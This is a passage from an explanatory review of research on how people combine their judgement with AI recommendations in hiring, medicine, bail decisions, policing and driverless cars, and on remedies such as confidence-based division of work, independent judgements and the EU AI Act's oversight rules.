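The transcripts suggest how the AI may have helped. It covered more topics on average, and slightly more of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview (42%, compared with 39% for human recruiters). Jabarian and Henkel put more weight on consistency. Recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, so some of the apparent differences between applicants come from the interviewers, and the AI reduced this noise. The experiment compares averages, so an unusually good interviewer might still draw out more than the AI did.

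The AI had drawbacks too. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews. Applicants found these interviews less natural. They also asked fewer questions, which might leave them knowing less about the job. But 3.3% of survey respondents reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

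*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that one company, one country and one type of job are a narrow basis for general claims. Structured interviews for similar jobs also suit an AI well. A doctor who has to tell a patient's fear from the patient's symptoms, or a social worker talking to a frightened child, needs skills that this experiment did not test. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.)

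### When a person passes on the AI's advice

A clinician who receives good advice from an AI still has to explain it to a patient, who may misunderstand it, distrust it or ignore it. Any of these can make the outcome worse, even when the clinician's decision was right. Most of the research on this measures what people think of the clinician or the message, and very little measures what patients then decide.

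Patients may trust a clinician less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians whose descriptions either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. They considered the AI users less competent, trustworthy and empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them, even when the physician used AI only for administration. The differences were small. Ratings averaged just under 4 when AI was not mentioned and were 0.1 to 0.3 points lower when it was, with a slightly larger drop in willingness to make an appointment.

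Yet people often like what an AI writes. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared chatbots' and physicians' replies to patients on an online forum. Readers rated the chatbots' replies higher for empathy and quality, and trusted them more. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that they believed a physician had written. A clinician who wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to pass on the AI's words without mentioning the AI, much as the freelancers in Almog's experiment had a reason to hide how often they relied on it. But patients who do not know where the advice came from cannot ask how far to trust it.

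People also seem to want a human to deliver serious news. In focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, patients rated their comfort with several uses of AI from 1 to 5. They gave 4.2 to software that takes notes during an appointment and 3.9 to software that supports the doctor's decisions, but only 1.7 to a computer-generated person who tells them their diagnosis. The patients were reacting to imagined situations, and the job applicants show that people may accept an AI more readily when they meet one.

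Little is therefore known about how much a clinician's interpersonal skill adds to or takes away from an AI's advice. To measure it, researchers could give clinicians the same AI advice, train a random half of them to explain it, and record what their patients understood and did. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, because a persuasive clinician makes patients more likely to follow bad advice as well as good. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and two clinicians pass on all its advice, but the first clinician's patients follow 70% of it and the second's follow 95%. Among 1,000 patients, the second clinician would get 225 more to follow correct advice and 25 more to follow wrong advice.

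## What has been found in courts, hiring, policing and driving?

In one large American city, most bail judges released riskier defendants than an algorithm would have released, despite seeing its recommendations. About one judge in ten seems to have done better than the algorithm. Evidence from hiring also suggests that people who overrule an algorithm usually get worse results. But in a bail experiment in Wisconsin, an algorithm acting alone would have been needlessly harsh more often than the judge. In policing and driving, much of what is known about real decisions comes from single incidents.

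### Why bail decisions are hard to score

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. If the judge releases someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime, the court usually finds out. But nobody learns that a detention was a mistake, because detained defendants have no chance to show that they would have done neither.

This gap in the records makes it hard to compare a judge with an algorithm. The algorithm would have released some of the people the judge detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Looking only at the people judges released doesn't solve the problem, since the judges may have picked the safer ones.

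Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to compare judges with an algorithm even though no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. If the researchers had only assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

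Their solution depends on how the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so it is largely a matter of luck which judge a defendant gets, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone whose risk score is below a certain level, so for them few outcomes are missing. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share of them the judge released against the share of those released who went on to misbehave.
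2. Fit a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cutoff went free, as they would if the algorithm decided alone with that cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs. The result is a curve that gives the algorithm's misconduct rate for each share of defendants it might release.

Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases 95% of defendants may see more misconduct than one who releases 75%, without being any worse at telling who is dangerous.

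### What the judges added

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. After correcting for sampling noise, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% one. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

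The study even suggests that the court would have had a lower misconduct rate if it had released everyone. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% misbehaved, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. But that 9% has a standard error of about 6 points, because a small error in the estimate for all defendants produces a much larger error in the estimate for the 17% who were detained. A more flexible extrapolation gives 13.5% for all defendants, which would mean that fewer than 2% of those detained would have misbehaved. That is hard to believe, which gives some reason to doubt the exact figures.

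The main finding holds up better. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and set limits on what the remaining defendants might have done, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges don't seem to have been pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when only violent crimes counted, or when each offence was weighted by its cost to society, so a focus on preventing serious crimes doesn't seem to explain them. The judges also don't seem to have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones.

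The 10% of judges who did better show that a person can add something to this decision. Their true share is uncertain and could be anywhere from near zero to a fifth. Still, judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they were no more experienced. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but this may be a coincidence, since it was the only link found among the several background characteristics tested. Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm for similar kinds of defendants, judging by the facts the algorithm used, but they differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions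 from the algorithm's facts alone. The better judges did better than this model and the weaker judges did worse, so the other information was improving the better judges' decisions and harming the weaker judges' decisions.

Vivid but irrelevant events caused some of the harm. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable drop in misconduct. They also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

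These judges had little chance to learn anything the report left out. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who had half an hour with each defendant might learn more facts that should affect the decision, or might only form more misleading impressions.

### A bail experiment that points the other way

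Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history, comes with a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw the PSA before deciding in a random half of 1,891 cases.

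Randomisation solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose that 750 of every 1,000 arrested people would stay out of trouble if released without bail. That number should be about the same in both groups because chance decides which cases get the PSA. If the judge releases 600 of these people without bail in one group and 620 in the other, then about 20 fewer people in the second group faced bail they didn't need. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing which people faced unnecessary bail or that the total was 750.

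By this method, showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the accuracy of the decisions. The judge went against its recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

The PSA never decided bail on its own in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have produced. Even in the best case, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on substantially more people than the judge did. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM that is now old, and it was also harsher than the judge.

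Whether the PSA alone is worse overall than the judge depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is. The judge clearly does better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. Many people would say that the crime is worse, and for them the data do not settle whether the judge or the PSA alone is better. The PSA alone is not clearly better under any weighting of the errors.

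### How both results can be true

The two studies handled the algorithm's cutoff differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including its cutoff for demanding bail. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the algorithm released as many people as the judge did. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions because its cutoff is too strict.

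Here is an invented example with 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a crime if released:

| | Judge | Algorithm with its own cutoff | Algorithm at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Released and committed a crime | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Detained needlessly | 14 | 28 | 12 |
| Total errors | 28 | 36 | 24 |

This algorithm makes eight more errors than the judge at its own cutoff, but four fewer when the cutoff is set to match the judge's release rate. A court that saw only the first result might reject a useful tool when it needed only to change the cutoff.

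The cutoff mattered less in the mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm there recommended release for about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, so the two were about equally strict. The city had also developed its own tool and updated it several times to suit its defendants. In Dane County, when the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher.

The cutoff may not be the whole explanation, since nobody has shown that the PSA ranked people better than the Dane County judge did. That judge may have been unusually good, like the best tenth in the other study. The results are also provisional, because they come from about 40% of the trial's cases and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. For an average judge with a well-adjusted tool, the larger study is the better guide, but a court should check its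 tool's cutoff before concluding that its judges are the problem.

### Hiring

Employers also never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. One way to approach this problem is to compare managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a job test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who often overrode the test ended up with worse hires overall.

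If managers overrode the test mainly because they had learned something useful about an applicant, those who did it often should have hired people who were at least as good. The result suggests that many overrides came from bias or error instead, but it does not show that every override did harm. A manager with poor judgement might override often and also make other mistakes that drive good staff away. The link also may not hold elsewhere, since how often the bail judges overrode did not predict how well they did.

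In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua avoided the problem by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess people whose ability was already known. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and had to decide whom to invite for an interview based only on mathematical ability. The people described in the résumés had taken an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known even for those a recruiter rejected.

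Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, a lower-quality AI, a higher-quality AI or a perfect one, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with the lower-quality AI, and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate.

A simple model explains how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by studying a résumé closely, but the effort is only worth it if the AI's chance of being wrong is above 20%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter studies every résumé and gets them all right. With one that is right 85% of the time, studying no longer seems worthwhile, so the recruiter accepts the AI's answers and gets 85% right. The recruiter's choice is reasonable in both cases,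 but accuracy returns to 100% only if the AI is perfect.

The model's weak point is its assumption that effort leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy. That is true if a careful person can add something the AI lacks. But if careful people are still much less accurate than the AI, those who stop trying and accept its answers will do better.

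Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that this was the recruiters' situation. Collins worked out their accuracy from the regression results in Dell'Acqua's working paper:

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Lower-quality AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Higher-quality AI | 85% | 74.4% |

By these figures, recruiters with the higher-quality AI would have made about five more correct decisions out of 44 if they had accepted all its recommendations. To miss that many, they must have overridden it on at least one résumé in ten. So they deferred to the AI less than the paper's title suggests, and Collins complains that they "aren't asleep enough". The joint decisions were no better with an AI that was 10 points more accurate, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance.

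Collins reconstructed these figures by assuming that Dell'Acqua used a linear regression. That seems likely from the size of the coefficients, but a different kind of regression would give different percentages. The conclusion would still hold with some error in the figures, because the recruiters would have to be about 10 points more accurate than Collins estimates to match the better AI.

If the reconstruction is right, it also weakens the paper's best-known claim, because the two groups with AI differed by only one point in accuracy. They differed more clearly on a measure that accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision, but even that difference was barely statistically significant. Collins expects that a repeat of the experiment would not find the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. By Collins's figures, recruiters with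 the good AI did two points better than recruiters with no AI, whereas in a popular version of the story, in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, they did worse.

It is also unclear why the recruiters with the better AI were less careful. They read that it performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the accuracy figures. If so, an employer might keep recruiters careful with the better AI by describing it less enthusiastically.

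Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters were better than inexperienced ones at improving on the lower-quality AI, but did worse with the higher-quality AI. Their independence could only do harm when the AI was perfect, since any change to its answers was a mistake. This fits the earlier evidence that experience brings both better judgement and more algorithm aversion.

Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for guessing someone's mathematical ability from a résumé. But real recruiters also judge things that no test has measured, and may learn something in an interview that the résumé leaves out. The experiment allowed neither, so it provides little evidence about whether recruiters should make the final hiring decision.

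### Policing

Police use face-recognition software to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a large database. The software returns a list of similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is a match. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this last step in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with much more training were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

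Daily practice probably taught the passport officers so little because they seldom found out when they were wrong. An officer who overlooks a fraudulent application may never hear of it. The study shows that the accuracy of the software is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process. It does not show that the officers made the result worse than the AI alone, because the AI produces only a list of possible matches, not a decision.

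In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. Police then put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked out Williams, who was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023, police in the same city arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. That case also began with a false match, which a witness then seemed to confirm from a photo line-up.

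Each arrest rested on two overlapping pieces of evidence, the software's match and the witness's choice. The software searches for the faces most like the one in the image, so if it picks an innocent person, that person will probably look like the culprit, and a witness is then likely to make the same mistake. An officer who treats the line-up as independent confirmation is counting much of the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their AI's predictions. In both cases the result was over-reliance on a wrong match.

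### The school bus in Austin

A driverless car has nobody inside to take over, but a human may still help it decide what to do. When the right action is unclear, the software can send a question to a remote agent, who sees information from the car and answers. At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, these agents advise the cars but do not steer them. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

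One of these exchanges went wrong in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

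Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no collision.

The agent's answer was wrong, and the car set off after receiving it. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or reported why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered in a hurry. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) includes the questions of whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local licence, but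 this agent was in Michigan. A slow connection is not an obvious explanation either, because Waymo gives its typical delay within the United States as 150 milliseconds, and four vehicles passed the stopped bus before the agent replied.

Waymo had also told Senator Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestion. In this case, the car cautiously stopped and requested help, but its software did not reject the agent's wrong answer and no other safeguard caught it.

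In earlier incidents, the fault lay in the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then moved off by themselves. A change to how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour had made it treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident with the remote agent.

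The update does not seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026, the same regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after the update, and it has not yet determined their cause. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Some of the later incidents may have involved a remote agent's mistake, and others a remaining software fault.

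### What a single incident can prove

The Austin case is enough to prove that a remote agent can give a driverless car a wrong answer and that the car may act on it, so the software does not always reject unsafe advice. An investigation can also reconstruct the exact order of events, which statistical studies can rarely do. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, but their data are too noisy for them to identify those judges reliably, let alone tell which of nearly 7,000 overrides were mistakes.

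A single incident cannot show whether people make the decisions worse overall. For example, Waymo cars might be unsure what to do at 1,000 stopped school buses and, with the agents' advice, wrongly pass ten of them. If the cars would have wrongly passed 100 without advice, the agents prevented 90 violations. If the cars would have waited every time, the agents caused all ten. In either case, an investigator who looked at one of the ten would see a car that had stopped and a person who told it that the signals were off.

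Under the break-even condition, the incident counts as one correct action spoiled, but nobody outside the company knows how many wrong actions the agents corrected. Counting it this way also assumes that the car would have stayed stopped without an answer. It might have moved anyway, because stopped cars had moved off unprompted during the earlier software fault.

The arrests in Detroit have the same limitation. They show that officers and witnesses can endorse a false match, but not how many false matches officers rejected before anyone was arrested. To judge the remote agents fairly, we would need to know how often they answer, how often they are right, and what the car would have done without them. Senator Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their agents answer, and all seven refused to say.

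## What keeps a person from making the decision worse?

The most promising remedies limit which of the AI's answers a person can change, or keep the person's judgement and the AI's separate until both have been made. In one study, an AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, which gave more accurate results than either achieved alone. Explanations and training mostly change how far people trust the AI, so they often make people less likely to accept its wrong answers but more likely to reject its right ones, or the reverse. European law will require competent overseers, but not before December 2027. For some routine decisions, the best remedy may be to let the AI decide alone.

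### Changing the order of work

In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 physicians worked through the same written cases as in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, this time with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. (The 90% reported for the AI alone comes from the paper's summary, while its results section gives 87%.)

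Ordinary GPT-4 had raised scores by only 2 points in the earlier trial. The new arrangement addressed two ways physicians can lose good advice. Physicians pasted the whole case into the AI, so it had every fact they had. Those who answered first got a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on both views, and then had to keep or revise their answers.

The trial cannot prove that these changes caused the improvement, because nobody in it used an ordinary chatbot. Only 8% of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, so they may have been better at using it. The 75% is the average of the first answers from physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, not the result of a separate control group, so some of their gain may come from looking at each case twice.

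Seeing the AI's opinion first made more difference to the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. The group that did so scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the other group, consulting the AI raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The AI may have been less useful as a second opinion because it had already seen the physician's answers. It was told to analyse the case before considering them, but it does not seem to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. If the AI adopts a physician's mistake, it cannot correct it. Software could prevent this by sending the AI only the case at first, then adding the physician's answers after the AI has given its own.

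In the heart-sound trial, forming a view before seeing the AI's advice showed no sign of helping. People usually argue for that order because they think a physician who has already formed a view is harder to sway.

### Explaining the AI's reasons

If an AI gives its reasons, a person can in principle check them and reject answers that rest on bad ones. This works only if the AI's wrong answers come with noticeably worse reasons than its right ones. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 Chinese medical students. For each of 15 written cases, the students divided 100 points among five possible drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation and could then move their points. About half also read GPT-4o's reasons.

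Explanations raised the share of points on the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o's recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 percentage points when the recommendation was wrong. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, so explanations raised the share by 3.3 percentage points overall. If students reacted the same way to other AIs, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time (4.9/(4.9 + 6.3)).

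That standard is easy to meet, and it makes explanations look better than they did in the skin study, where lay people also followed an LLM's reasoning whether it was right or wrong. But an average gain is little reassurance if the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones. Students who read an explanation also became more confident when the AI was wrong, which makes them less likely to ask anyone else.

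Showing students the AI's probabilities, a popular safeguard, increased the damage from an explanation of a wrong answer from 3.1 points to 6.6. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to encourage caution.

In an exploratory analysis, capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations of right answers and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, explanations leave these students slightly worse off. Students who were often wrong but felt certain benefited most. Khanna and colleagues propose explaining only some answers, such as the 15% the AI is most confident about. They calculated the benefits of this policy from their results and have not tested it.

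Showing people evidence without a conclusion may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this people saw. On the sentences the fact-checker found hardest, seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

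Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly reduced it when the AI was wrong. Seeing a verdict can lead people to stop judging the quotations for themselves. In a later round, when people had more practice, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy.

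### Training people and telling them how they are doing

Training people to recognise an AI's mistakes can just make them more suspicious of it. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), most of the 234 participants first practised on eight hotel reviews that an AI had labelled as real or fake. They decided whether each label was right, corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, and immediately learned what they had missed. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but were no better at choosing when to rely on it.

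The choice of examples probably contributed, because the AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, and people who have just seen an AI fail half the time have good reason to distrust it. Trainers need many errors to teach from, but they should also tell people how rare those errors are in normal use. Even a much longer course leaves a good deal of over-reliance. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs and still scored lower when some of the advice was wrong.

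Teaching people the task itself may help them more than teaching them about the AI. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. They came from the same pool of workers, who had more practice by the last round. Some of the improvement may be due to weaker workers dropping out, but people who are better at the task have more right answers of their own to weigh against the AI's wrong ones.

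Caplin and colleagues' results suggest that people would gain more from an AI if they knew how accurate they were themselves. A 2023 experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this on logic questions, using a tutorial that gave people feedback on their practice answers. The tutorial helped people who overrated themselves to judge their scores better and use the AI more sensibly. However, it may have made people who underrated themselves use the AI less well, so an employer should probably not give everyone the same lesson.

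In a workplace, the most useful feedback would be a record of how a person's overrides of the AI turned out. The reviewer in the first worked example would learn that only 40% of their 75 overrides were right, which can't be seen from their overall accuracy of 88.5%. But with 75 overrides the margin of error is still about 11 points either way, so the employer could not quite rule out that this reviewer's overrides are right as often as they are wrong. The record also requires someone to learn the right answer, and a bail court never learns it for the people it detains.

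### Having the AI ask for missing facts

Getting the AI to ask questions improves its answer, while most other remedies try to improve what people do with that answer. In the earlier example, incomplete descriptions cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and the joint decision was right 82% of the time. If the model's questions recovered half of the lost accuracy, the joint decision would be right about 85% of the time, even if people got no better at judging advice.

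The evidence for having models ask questions first is still limited and comes mainly from studies with simulated patients. Hua and colleagues found that models told to do this may still miss the decisive fact. Needless questions also waste time, and users may learn to ignore them.

When the facts are already in a record, it is simpler to give the AI the record, as the physicians did when they pasted in whole cases. This creates a different problem if the record is wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, worries about plausible recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses. A physician who sees only the recommendation may be unable to check the information it was based on.

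### Letting the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest

An organisation can use the AI's confidence to divide the work. It sets a threshold, lets the AI's answer take effect in every case above it, and gives the other cases to people. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common answer. The threshold was 0.62. (The first row below is calculated from the other two.)

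| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences it was unsure about. The AI was right on about 169 of those, and people were right on about 200. Giving those sentences to people therefore corrected a net 30, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people could also see the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

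Handing people only the cases the AI is unsure about works because they can't make its confident answers worse. The AI's confidence must fall when it is likely to be wrong, and people's accuracy must fall less than the AI's on the same cases. If their accuracy falls just as much, handing those cases over gains nothing.

The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. By the figures in the table, the AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them, more than half, were above the threshold and would have gone unchecked. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on a new batch would probably be smaller. The human answers are also majority votes among an average of more than five people per sentence, which few employers would pay for.

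Another option is to divide the evidence instead of the cases. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring points out that a slightly weaker AI can produce better joint decisions if it draws on information the person does not have, because no information is then counted twice. Amin and colleagues' formula shows how a buyer who compares only the AIs' own scores can choose the wrong one. With the same background knowledge and personal evidence as in the earlier example, an AI with τ_A = 1 and an overlap of 0.6 gives a joint loss of 0.467, while a weaker AI with τ_A = 0.75 and no overlap gives 0.364.

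### Keeping the two judgements separate

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing sets of data, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. The new arrangement was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. Its advantage came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right:

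| When the person and the AI disagreed at first | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answer prevailed | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong AI answer rejected | 80% | 47% |

People who had already made up their minds mostly kept their answer whatever the AI recommended. A second person had no answer to defend, but also accepted the AI's mistakes more often, presumably because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. Using a second person therefore did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

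Beating the usual arrangement is easier than beating the AI alone. Under this system, the final decision departs from the AI's only if two people independently reject its answer. Suppose both people have accuracy *h*, the AI has accuracy *a*, there are two possible answers, and all errors are independent. Two people repair an AI error with probability *h*² and spoil a correct answer with probability (1 − *h*)². They improve on the AI only if:

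(1 − *a*)*h*² > *a*(1 − *h*)²

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy each person needs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

So people who are clearly less accurate than the AI can still improve its decisions if two of them must agree to overrule it. In practice they would have to be more accurate than the table suggests, because they make some of the same errors as each other and the AI. In the datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the new arrangement narrowed the gap.

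The system needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. An employer could reserve this role for its best people. For the least accurate third of participants, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third gave results 17 points better than AI advice did. All these figures come from recombining decisions people had already made, so they leave out anything that might change in a real workplace. For example, a first reader may take less care knowing that someone else will settle the difficult cases.

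### Requiring competence by law

The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to ensure that people can oversee high-risk AI systems competently. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

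Neither article applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act's general provisions, including an article on AI literacy, have applied since February 2025, but they set no standard for the people who oversee a particular system.

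Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 and not substantially modified since could therefore stay exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

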